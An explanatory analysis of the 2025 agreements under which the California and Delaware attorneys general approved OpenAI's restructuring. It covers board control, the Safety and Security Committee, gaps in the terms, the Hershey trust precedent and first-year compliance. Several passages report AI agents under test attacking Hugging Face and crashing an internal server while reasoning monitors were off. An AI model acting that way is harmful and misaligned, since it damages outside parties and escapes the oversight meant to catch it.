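The attorneys general could threaten to ask a court to block the deal. Bonta was prepared to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asianet Newsable summarises. The threat was strong because OpenAI had a deadline. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the Japanese investor and its partners would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not finished its recapitalization by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026, so missing the deadline could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. An earlier round of $6.6 billion would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not converted, according to The Fletcher School.

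The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI without winning a trial. They signed the agreements with about nine weeks left in 2025, and a temporary order lasting through the winter might have done OpenAI most of the harm that losing a trial would have. In the Hershey case, too, a court issued a temporary order, and no court ever ruled on the sale itself.

OpenAI also had leverage. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes a heavy lobbying campaign, and OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to California's economy. A suit that left the company short of money would also have hurt the nonprofit, because almost all of the nonprofit's wealth was its claim on the company.

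The attorneys general lost most of their leverage when the deal closed. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*), and a judge would be reluctant to unwind an exchange that investors had relied on so heavily. After the closing, the attorneys general were left with the wording of their documents and their ordinary powers over charities.

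### Two documents with mostly the same terms

The California memorandum is an agreement in 28 numbered paragraphs between the California Attorney General and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group, the company, is not itself a party. Many of the paragraphs describe what the company will do, so if it doesn't comply, the natural defendant is the Foundation, which controls it. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the charity, a small detail that fits critics' view that the company runs the Foundation.

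Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection that depends on a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares it paragraph by paragraph with California's agreement, and nearly all of the substantive terms appear in both. Only California's agreement includes the headquarters commitment and the clause about assets that benefit Californians. In its summary of the terms, the Delaware Department of Justice does not mention where OpenAI must have its offices.

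With two versions, if a later attorney general in one state loses interest, the other state's attorney general can still act on almost the same promises. Delaware is probably better placed to argue about the directors' duties, because both documents base those duties on Delaware law.

### Choosing directors and approving major changes

Paragraph 2 of the memorandum secures the Foundation's sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and its shared power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation held 26% of the votes at closing, so removing a director without its support would have required about 90% of the remaining votes, including Microsoft's.

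Paragraph 5 adds that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. An attorney general can therefore challenge them for appointing a company director or failing to remove one. The attorney general would have to show a breach of duty, and the Kirby case suggests that judges want to see harm to the charity first.

Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval before it does any of six things:

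- changes its corporate governance guidelines
- changes its stated mission
- agrees to sell itself or its material assets
- issues more Class N shares
- creates other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some ordinary shares
- changes its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

Each approval is a decision by a charity's board, so an attorney general can judge it by charity law even when the company makes the underlying deal. This helps with the problem New York's attorney general faced in 1980, when a court would not let him sue a charity-owned company directly. An attorney general can also ask to see the written approval and the board's reasons for it. The overlap between the boards weakens this check, since most of the Foundation's directors would be approving something they had probably already voted for as directors of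 the company.

### Deciding safety questions on the mission alone

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety or security, instead of balancing interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. The company's certificate must include this rule.

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first three months, and testers find a dangerous flaw that would take three months to fix. In deciding whether to delay the release, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $5 billion against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to.

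Directors can still argue that delay would harm the mission. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission, and the Charter holds that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. OpenAI told California in 2025 that it could not ensure beneficial AI if it failed to keep up with better-funded rivals. A director who believes this can treat revenue as a means to the mission and reach the same decision as before. Paragraph 8 still matters because the director has to state that argument, and an attorney general with technical advisers can test whether it holds for a particular model.

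The Charter, however, commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But *Not For Private Gain* notes that the commitment is not in the company's certificate, and concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

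Neither paragraph 8 nor the company's certificate defines "safety and security", a gap Aguilar and Bracy (2026) criticize in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Paragraph 8 includes everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, so its reach depends partly on which matters go to that committee. It surely covers a decision to test a model on the open internet, but probably not lobbying against an AI safety law. Not For Private Gain regrets that lobbying is probably left out, because commercial interests could easily conflict with the mission there.

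### The Safety and Security Committee

Paragraph 9 keeps this committee inside the Foundation and provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with its practice before the restructuring. That practice is based on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. California must promptly receive the contract and any material amendment to it, so the attorney general can compare the committee's conduct with rules the public cannot read.

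Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle pursue its members for breach of duty. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the paragraph sets no minimum number of days.

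The wording covers the release of models more clearly than their testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. Paragraph 9 does cover "model development", and the committee's power to require other measures may let it stop a test or a training run, but an explicit clause would have removed the doubt.

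Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board but lets him attend board meetings and receive board papers. No such rule applies to the other members. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needs more independence to work effectively. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to play a "pretty active role" but said much would depend on who its members were.

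Paragraph 12, on teenagers, is much weaker. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teens and others. Almost any measure would satisfy this promise, so an attorney general who wanted to protect teenagers would do better to rely on consumer protection law.

### Staff, models and separate directors

Part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of engineers by themselves. Paragraph 13 therefore requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and technology that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

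This is one of the better-drafted terms because it specifies who wins a dispute. It also lets the attorney general simply ask whether the safety committee has its own engineers. If it has none, the Foundation's directors have to explain why they didn't ask for any, and they cannot use the company's costs as an excuse.

Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. California's text refers to a "current" director, which, read literally, means that someone already on both boards would step down from the company's. Delaware's summary requires at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, a new recruit, clearly satisfies Delaware's version. He satisfies California's only if "current" means current at the deadline. That reading seems to fit the clause's purpose better, but it is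 not the plainest meaning of the text.

The term also requires two separate directors rather than a set share of the board. Two would have been a quarter of the eight-member board the Foundation had in early summer 2026. They are 18% of the present board of 11, and the board could grow again without breaking the promise.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the company's own board decides. When the deal closed, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the company's board. Obsolete argued that four of the eight plausibly failed the test: Altman as an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo because they ran businesses that were OpenAI customers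 or could gain from its growth. If all four failed, the company's board lacked the required majority.

The board had decided otherwise, and the attorneys general accepted its judgment. An attorney general who wanted to contest it would probably have to show that no reasonable board could have reached the same decision. A fixed rule, such as one excluding anyone whose firm does more than a stated amount of business with OpenAI, would be easier to enforce. Under paragraph 21, directors who sit on both boards receive yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the charity's directors when to put the charity first.

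### Meetings, notice and costs

Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. This gives the office regular access to company executives without a subpoena. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission, but the paragraph gives the office no general right to see documents or minutes.

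Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20 the attorney general can hire experts to review such a proposal, and the Foundation must reimburse reasonable costs. The reimbursement covers only these reviews, so the state has to pay if the office wants engineers to assess whether the safety committee is doing its job when no such proposal is pending.

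### A proposed sale, day by day

Suppose that in early 2027 a large technology company offers to buy OpenAI Group, and OpenAI Group's directors like the price. Paragraph 7 bars OpenAI Group from signing a sale agreement until the Foundation approves it in writing, and paragraph 19 bars the Foundation from approving it until California has had 21 days' notice. The buyer and dates in this example are invented.

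| Date (2027) | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 6 p.m. | The Foundation sends its notice | A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day |
| Monday 8 March | The office finds that the notice omits payments promised to executives | An incomplete notice does not count as filed |
| Monday 15 March, 11 a.m. | The Foundation supplies the missing facts | The 21 days begin |
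| Tuesday 16 March | The office hires a bank and an AI safety expert | The Foundation pays reasonable costs |
| Wednesday 24 March | The office files for an injunction, if it wants one | A judge needs time to hear both sides |
| Monday 5 April | The Foundation may approve, and the company may sign | The notice period is over |

The filing date is based on the Hershey case, in which the judge ruled 12 days after the attorney general asked him to stop the trustees from committing to a sale. Filing 12 days before 5 April would leave the experts nine days to value OpenAI and assess what the buyer would do with its models. The office could ask for a few more days, but the Foundation could refuse.

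The rule on incomplete notices is therefore useful to an office that needs time. The memorandum requires "all material facts" but doesn't specify who decides whether a notice contains them, so the office has good reason to ask early for rival bids, board minutes and the safety committee's opinion. If the Foundation insisted that its notice was complete, the San Francisco Superior Court would decide under paragraph 24.

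After receiving notice, the attorney general could stop the sale only by persuading a judge that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties by approving it. With OpenAI, that argument could rest on more than the price, because the mission is about influence over AI and the Foundation would be selling its influence. Competition authorities would probably spend months reviewing a purchase of this size, so the attorney general would still have time to sue before the sale closed, though by then the buyer would hold a signed contract.

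A buyer could also take much of the business without triggering the notice rule. Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's approval for a sale of the company's material assets, but paragraph 19 requires notice only of a "change of control", which the memorandum does not define. If OpenAI Group sold its models and data centres without any change in its shareholders, the Foundation might argue that no notice was due. Hiring away the staff, as Microsoft offered to do in November 2023, would need neither approval nor notice.

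### What the terms leave open

If the Foundation's board gave up its Class N shares, the Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and its veto over major changes. The company's certificate requires safety decisions to rest on the mission alone, and that rule would then be easier to remove because the Foundation could no longer block changes to the certificate.

If the Foundation surrendered its Class N shares, the attorney general should get 21 days' notice, because that looks like a change of control. But paragraph 19 applies when the Foundation "consents" to a change of control, and a lawyer could argue that surrendering its own shares is something else. Aguilar and Bracy call the structure a liability that OpenAI's competitors don't have. Future public shareholders may agree and press the board to end it. The drafters could have closed this gap by adding the surrender of Class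 N shares to the list and requiring court approval for it.

The memorandum also does not protect the Foundation against dilution, the fall in its percentage when the company sells new shares to others. If the Foundation now holds about 22% and the company each year sells new shares equal to 10% of the total after the sale, the Foundation will hold about 13% after five years. It would still appoint every director, but the other shareholders could remove one with about 77% of their votes, compared with 90% at closing. The Foundation could also sell all its ordinary shares and keep control of the company with no financial stake in its performance.

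The memorandum also sets no minimum for what the Foundation must spend on its charitable work. When the deal closed, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI risks, but it gave no timetable, and the memorandum does not mention the commitment. If the Foundation hoarded its wealth for decades, an attorney general would have to rely on its general duty to carry out its charitable purpose.

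The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI published its annual report on the mission a year late, the office's only remedy under the memorandum would be to ask the San Francisco court for an order. Fining the Foundation would be a poor solution because the money would come out of funds meant for the beneficiaries. A better one might be an automatic consequence that falls on the insiders, such as adding an independent director to the company's board for each missed deadline. In the suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant, but the civil penalties it seeks are based on other laws rather than the memorandum.

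Some of the closing terms favour the state. The attorney general promised only not to object to the recapitalization and reserved all other rights. The memorandum has no end date, and under paragraph 27 both sides must agree in writing to end it. But that paragraph would also let a future attorney general release OpenAI by written agreement, without a hearing or public notice.

### The headquarters condition

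Paragraph 1 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the company in California. The introduction lists thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to the state, and future tax revenue. None of this bears on the Foundation's mission, which the company could serve equally well from another state.

The condition does less harm to OpenAI than Pennsylvania's intervention did to the Hershey school, because most of what OpenAI needs is already in San Francisco. The commitment to stay is also subject to the boards' fiduciary duties and to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission, so OpenAI could leave if the mission required it, after giving 21 days' notice.

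There is also a reasonable supervisory argument for the promise to stay in California, since a Foundation that moved away could eventually fall outside the state's authority. But Delaware would keep its authority, and the memorandum presents jobs and taxes, not supervision, as the background to the promise. If supervision had been the aim, it would have been more useful to require notice before the Foundation reincorporated in another state, since Delaware law defines its directors' duties, but the memorandum has no such term.

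It is unclear what Bonta gave up to get the condition. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman said publicly that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if sued. Asianet Newsable reports that a call in which Altman said he wanted OpenAI to stay in California helped bring about the agreement. If so, the company offered something it already wanted to do, and the attorney general may have settled for less on other points in return. Tougher terms on dilution and independence would have helped the beneficiaries most.

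### "Substantial improvement" or control in name only

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring from the start and still considers it contrary to OpenAI's mission. It nevertheless calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, and its comparison shows why:

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Agreements of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
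| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Do attorneys general have oversight? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the new commitments |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop competing and assist another project apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the Charter |

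The group also argues that attorneys general may end up supervising OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit has less power. Before the agreements, they could enforce only general duties such as loyalty. Now they can check specific promises and ask about them at regular meetings. The argument is a good one, because a missed deadline is much easier to prove than disloyalty.

Other critics think the powers hardly matter because of who holds them. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory before the final deal, and the group told both attorneys general that OpenAI had in effect functioned as a for-profit since November 2023. After the agreements, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit was still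 under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee.

Not For Private Gain makes this argument more sharply in a footnote to its otherwise favourable comparison. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, their power to appoint its board mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover by Musk. On that reading, the Class N shares protect OpenAI's leadership from large shareholders, as founders' shares do at other technology companies.

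The two verdicts differ less than they seem to, because the critics mostly don't dispute that the powers exist, and the campaigners who welcomed them doubt that the directors will use them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who thought the deal better than he had expected, is relying on the directors' legal duty to the mission, which attorneys general can enforce. But they need evidence to enforce it, and a vote by the safety committee leaves little evidence outside the Foundation. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission when it approved a model, but the memorandum doesn't require them.

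## Checking that the conditions are kept

The California memorandum has no end date, so someone has to check every year that its conditions are being kept, long after the lawyers and bankers who negotiated it have moved on to other work. How well a state does this depends a good deal on how many people it assigns to the job.

### How many people do the checking

The best national count of the people who supervise charities is about twelve years old. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and Columbia Law School ran in 2013 and 2014. The 48 states and territories that answered had about 355 people doing this work, counting lawyers and support staff together. That averages a little over seven each, but more than half had fewer than three, and in 31% the work took up less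 than one full-time job. Only 19% had ten or more.

A lawyer in one of the smaller offices probably also handles consumer fraud, and has little chance to become expert in charity law. When the researchers interviewed 39 officials, 62% named fundraising abuses among their most common areas of enforcement, and 36% named the way boards run charities. Almost every office wrote to charities about problems and most reached settlements, which seldom make the news. Lott and colleagues suggest that offices use these quieter methods partly because they have to protect a charity's assets as well as enforce the law, and bad publicity can drive donors away. That worry hardly applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which doesn't depend on donations.

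California has one of the larger operations. Its registry in Sacramento handles filings, and a legal and audit unit in Los Angeles and San Francisco investigates, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*. In 2017 the registry had more than 50 staff, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's notes on a talk by Elizabeth Kim, who signed the OpenAI memorandum for the state in 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Biennial Report 2023-2024* lists 549 employees in its Public Rights Division, but charitable trusts is only one of the division's twelve sections, which also include antitrust, environmental law and police practices.

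Those employees supervise more than 108,000 registered charities. Over two years the registry processed 139,071 annual renewals. If it still has about 50 people, each handles roughly 1,400 renewals a year, or about six every working day, on top of complaints, raffles and fundraisers' reports. At that pace they can check that a form is complete, but they can hardly check whether a board serves insiders. The registry has improved on its own measure, the number of charities behind with their filings, which fell from 62,000 in 2017 to some 28,000, or about 26% of charities, in late 2023.

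The standard form also works poorly for the OpenAI Foundation. On it, a charity reports whether it had loans or contracts with its own directors. The Foundation might truthfully answer no, because OpenAI Group signed the contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which two of the Foundation's directors own shares. Any useful check on a charity like this has to come from staff who look beyond the form.

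Delaware's staffing is harder to judge. The Delaware Department of Justice says it has more than 450 staff, but they handle everything from criminal prosecutions to family cases. The department hired a law firm and an investment bank for the OpenAI review. Temporary help like this works well for a single deal but is less suited to decades of supervision, because the consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave.

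States can add staff if they choose. In July 2023, California's legislature gave the antitrust section 20 new positions. Two or three engineers and an accountant working only on OpenAI would cost very little compared with the $167 billion they would be monitoring, though the state would have to pay for them itself.

### The Hershey trustees' agreements

Pennsylvania has tried supervision by written agreement for more than twenty years. In the summer of 2002, just as the plan to sell the chocolate company became public, Mike Fisher's office signed an agreement with the Hershey trustees and the school. The alumni association had been complaining to the office about how the trustees ran the school, and the agreement covered admissions and conflicts of interest, among other things.

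The 2002 agreement lasted less than a year. In 2003 Fisher's office replaced it with one that dropped or loosened many of the reforms. Most of the trustees had changed by then, so officials may have thought that the new board needed fewer rules. The alumni association sued to restore the 2002 terms, but Pennsylvania's highest court held that it had no standing. The two parties that signed the reforms could therefore undo them, and nobody else could object. California's memorandum has the same weakness, since its two parties can end it by written consent.

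The looser rules were in force in 2006, when the trust bought a golf course near the school for about $12 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2010 that this was well above the appraised value, and that the club's investors had included the Hershey Company's chief executive at the time of the sale. The trustees said the land would protect the school's homes from nearby development and give the school room to grow. The Inquirer also reported that some trustees earned several hundred thousand dollars a year by sitting on the boards of Hershey companies as well.

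The attorney general's office began an investigation that year. It ended in 2013 with another agreement and no lawsuit. The agreement limited the trustees' pay and years of service and tightened the rules on conflicts and land purchases. Seven years had passed since the purchase, so the agreement could not change the price.

By early 2016 the office believed that the trustees had already broken the new limits. Mark Pacella, the official who had warned an earlier board in 2001 about relying on one company, made the office's complaint. A further agreement that July set a ten-year limit on service, capped pay again and required several long-serving trustees to leave in stages. The ten-year limit is probably the most durable of these terms because anyone can check how long a trustee has served, while checking for conflicts of interest requires reading contracts.

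The office was still negotiating over who should sit on the board in June 2016, when Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits and owns Cadbury, offered about $107 a share, or $23 billion, for the Hershey Company. The company's directors refused, and Mondelez gave up in August. In December 2024 the trust turned down another approach from Mondelez, judging the price too low.

These refusals don't show that the trustees favoured insiders. Hershey's shares ended 2024 at about $170, so a trustee who thought $107 too little had a point. But the S&P 500 rose about 2.8-fold over the same period, against 1.6-fold for Hershey (both before dividends), and the trust could have put the money in an index fund. The trustees didn't know that in 2016, and they also had to consider the 2002 law, under which the attorney general could have made them prove that a sale was necessary. An outsider can't tell whether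 they refused because of the price, the law or loyalty to the town. The agreements on pay and terms of office did little to answer that, because they dealt more with the board's members than with its decisions.

Better rules also did not settle what information the trustees themselves could see. In 2021 Robert Heist, a member of the school's board, sued for financial records that he said it had withheld from him. A state lawyer who relies on what the board chooses to send is in a weak position if even a sitting member has to go to court for the accounts.

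### OpenAI's first year

Not For Private Gain went through the 2025 agreements line by line in early September 2026. Its results come out as follows:

| The campaigners' verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Both headquarters remain in California; the company still publishes the OpenAI Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors who sit on both boards |
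| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers; committees of independent directors |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 | Safety decisions based on the mission alone; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the first annual public report |

The largest group is the eight commitments classed as "presumed". Not For Private Gain found no sign of a breach, but for most of them it could not have detected one. The attorneys general can ask OpenAI about all eight and may already know the answers.

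The three doubtful verdicts are weaker than they look. The campaigners cite serious incidents caused by the company's models as a reason to question whether it decides safety matters on the mission alone. But directors who think only of the mission can still make bad decisions, so the incidents are weak evidence of their motives. On independence, the memorandum lets OpenAI Group's own board decide who qualifies, so the company probably meets the wording, whether or not the test is a good one.

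The complaint about resources seems aimed at the wrong party. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the Foundation needs, so the company has broken no condition if the Foundation never asked for engineers. The failure would then fall under the Foundation directors' own duty of care.

The OpenAI Report Card, which appeared a year after the agreements, is harsher. On nonprofit control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent, which is a fair summary of the evidence on the boards. On safety, it overstates some points. It says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly, which is stronger than the memorandum's wording. It also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring.

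The two groups of critics also disagree about the mission. The Report Card says that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain says the mission has not changed since. Both could be right if the wording that changed was in a summary of the mission and not in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum protects the certificate, so an official should compare its text from before and after the restructuring and ignore the summaries.

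OpenAI's account of the year is more favourable. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has testified that the committee has delayed models and met no resistance. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents the Foundation's growing budget as a way to share the benefits of AI and prepare society for its risks. None of this addresses the criticism about overlapping boards, but Kolter's testimony was under oath, which makes it better evidence than most of what either side has published.

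### The second separate director

The Foundation had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September. The Report Card calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, since it followed the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The choice of director matters more than the motive. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for someone with expertise in the matters the Foundation can veto, and Christiano, a safety researcher who has worked for the government, fits that description well. He also joined the safety committee, where he has one of four votes.

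The appointment came after two others that went the opposite way. In July the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. The share of the Foundation's directors who also serve on the company's board has moved like this:

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Share |
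|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, when the deal closed | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

A year of compliance reduced the overlap by seven percentage points. An official who checked only for a second separate director would have recorded a success, while one who looked only at the July appointments would have recorded a step backwards. The share in the last column takes account of both kinds of appointment, but an official should read it beside the number of directors on both boards, which rose from eight to nine even as the share fell.

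### Whether the safety committee acted

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up other models. So the committee has used its power, which critics of the restructuring had reason to doubt. But in the testimony the campaigners quote, Kolter doesn't say when the delays happened or how long they lasted. The committee already had this power in September 2024, so one or both of the delays it formally requested could predate the agreements. Their length matters because a week's delay to finish a test is routine, while three months without revenue from a finished model would test whether the mission comes first.

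His account also ends before the year's most serious failure. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own technical report to list the decisions that led up to the Hugging Face attack in July. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to a test they were running, and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

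Each was a decision about safety in model development, which the memorandum puts within the committee's oversight. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about any of them, though it seems more likely that nobody did. If the committee knew and agreed, its four members have to explain their judgment. If it didn't know, the fault lies with the system for informing it, and even the strongest veto in the industry would have been no use.

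Part-time directors can only decide matters that staff bring to them, so the company should have to report any serious incident to the committee within a day or two.

An official should also ask who decided on the pauses that followed and who approved the restart. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would slow its training and adopt new safeguards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. In late September it paused again and dropped the planned October release of a new model. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. These cautious decisions served the mission whoever made them, but the Foundation's control is really tested only when the company wants to go ahead and the committee doesn't.

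A written standard would help in judging the committee. OpenAI's main one is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, although the document calls for a review at least once a year. It therefore predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to demand safeguards. The framework was also supposed to specify safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of ability, but OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating for hacking skills before specifying them, and promised to update the framework later.

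In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with a California AI safety law and a European code of practice. The company faces penalties if it breaks this one, while the stronger framework is voluntary, so it has a reason to promise less in the document that carries penalties. An attorney general can't remove that incentive through the memorandum, but can ask the committee which of the two documents it applies.

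### Who works for the committee

As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The people the Foundation had hired worked on grants, finance and operations, and it was still looking for an executive director six months after announcing the search.

Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial points the same way. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the company does the research "and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, and nobody expects the Foundation to run a laboratory. But the agreements give the Foundation the final say on safety, and Taylor, its chair, didn't mention that.

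The committee might still have staff if OpenAI Group lent it employees. The services agreement between the two, which would mention this, is not public. Borrowed staff would know the systems well, but they would be reviewing colleagues and would expect to return to working with them. Two or three people whom the committee hires and pays itself would be more useful than a larger number on loan.

### Public reports and private meetings

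The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". On the natural reading, the first was due by late October 2026, and none had appeared by early September. The wording is unfortunate because a company can demonstrate progress by describing how many people use its products and leaving out what went wrong.

Not For Private Gain therefore drew up eight topics for the first report. OpenAI could easily answer several of them. It could publish the contract clause that defines "safety and security", say which directors it counts as independent and why, and confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing. Others are more sensitive, such as whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and how the company has prepared to keep its promise to stop competing with another project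 that is close to building artificial general intelligence safely.

Private meetings are the other source of information. If OpenAI kept to the schedule, California's office could by now have met senior company staff four times and members of the Foundation's board twice. Nothing about these meetings is public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since executives will speak more freely about security flaws if their words don't reach rivals or hackers. But the office could publish the dates and topics, which would show the public and the next attorney general that the meetings take place.

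California's officials treat investigations as confidential, so public silence doesn't mean that nothing is happening. Aguilar and Bracy learned that the state had an open investigation into OpenAI only because their coalition filed a public records request and the attorney general's office confirmed it. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is careful or idle than whether a director has resigned from a board.

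### How much the Foundation gives away

Grants are the easiest of the Foundation's activities to measure. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes. That is about 0.025% of the $167 billion it owned. The 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to the Foundation, but 5% of its assets would have been about $8.4 billion.

The comparison is unfair for 2025 because the Foundation held its stake for only the last 65 days of the year. Prorated for 65 days, 5% comes to about $1.5 billion, and the $41 million is still less than 3% of that. But private foundations generally have until the end of the following year to pay out the amount required for a given year, so the fair test of the first two months is what the Foundation paid out by the end of 2026.

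The OpenAI Foundation promised much more for 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports a plan to invest at least $1 billion during the year, while WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the same pledge as covering the next year, which would run to March 2027. In June much of the money had yet to be paid out. Inside Philanthropy listed $100 million for life sciences and disease, more than $130 million that staff were still finalising for protection against AI risks, and an initial $250 million for work on jobs and the economy.

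By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item about its tax filing. So it has kept the pledge only if approved grants count before they are paid. The $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025, and less than the $1.5 billion that the private foundation rule would have required for those 65 days alone.

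The Foundation has reasonable excuses for a slow start. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. To give away $8.4 billion, it would have had to increase its grants about 1,100-fold in a year or two, and a charity that tried would waste a great deal of money. Almost all of its wealth is also in shares that don't trade on a stock exchange.

The last excuse is weaker than it sounds. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, and some of them would presumably have bought $8 billion of shares from the Foundation instead. The Foundation would have kept control through its Class N shares. It may prefer to wait because it expects the shares to rise. But OpenAI's leaders expect very powerful AI within a few years, and grants to prepare for it will do more good before it arrives, so waiting makes less sense for the Foundation than it would for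 a museum. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take until about 2050 to give away the $25 billion it has promised.

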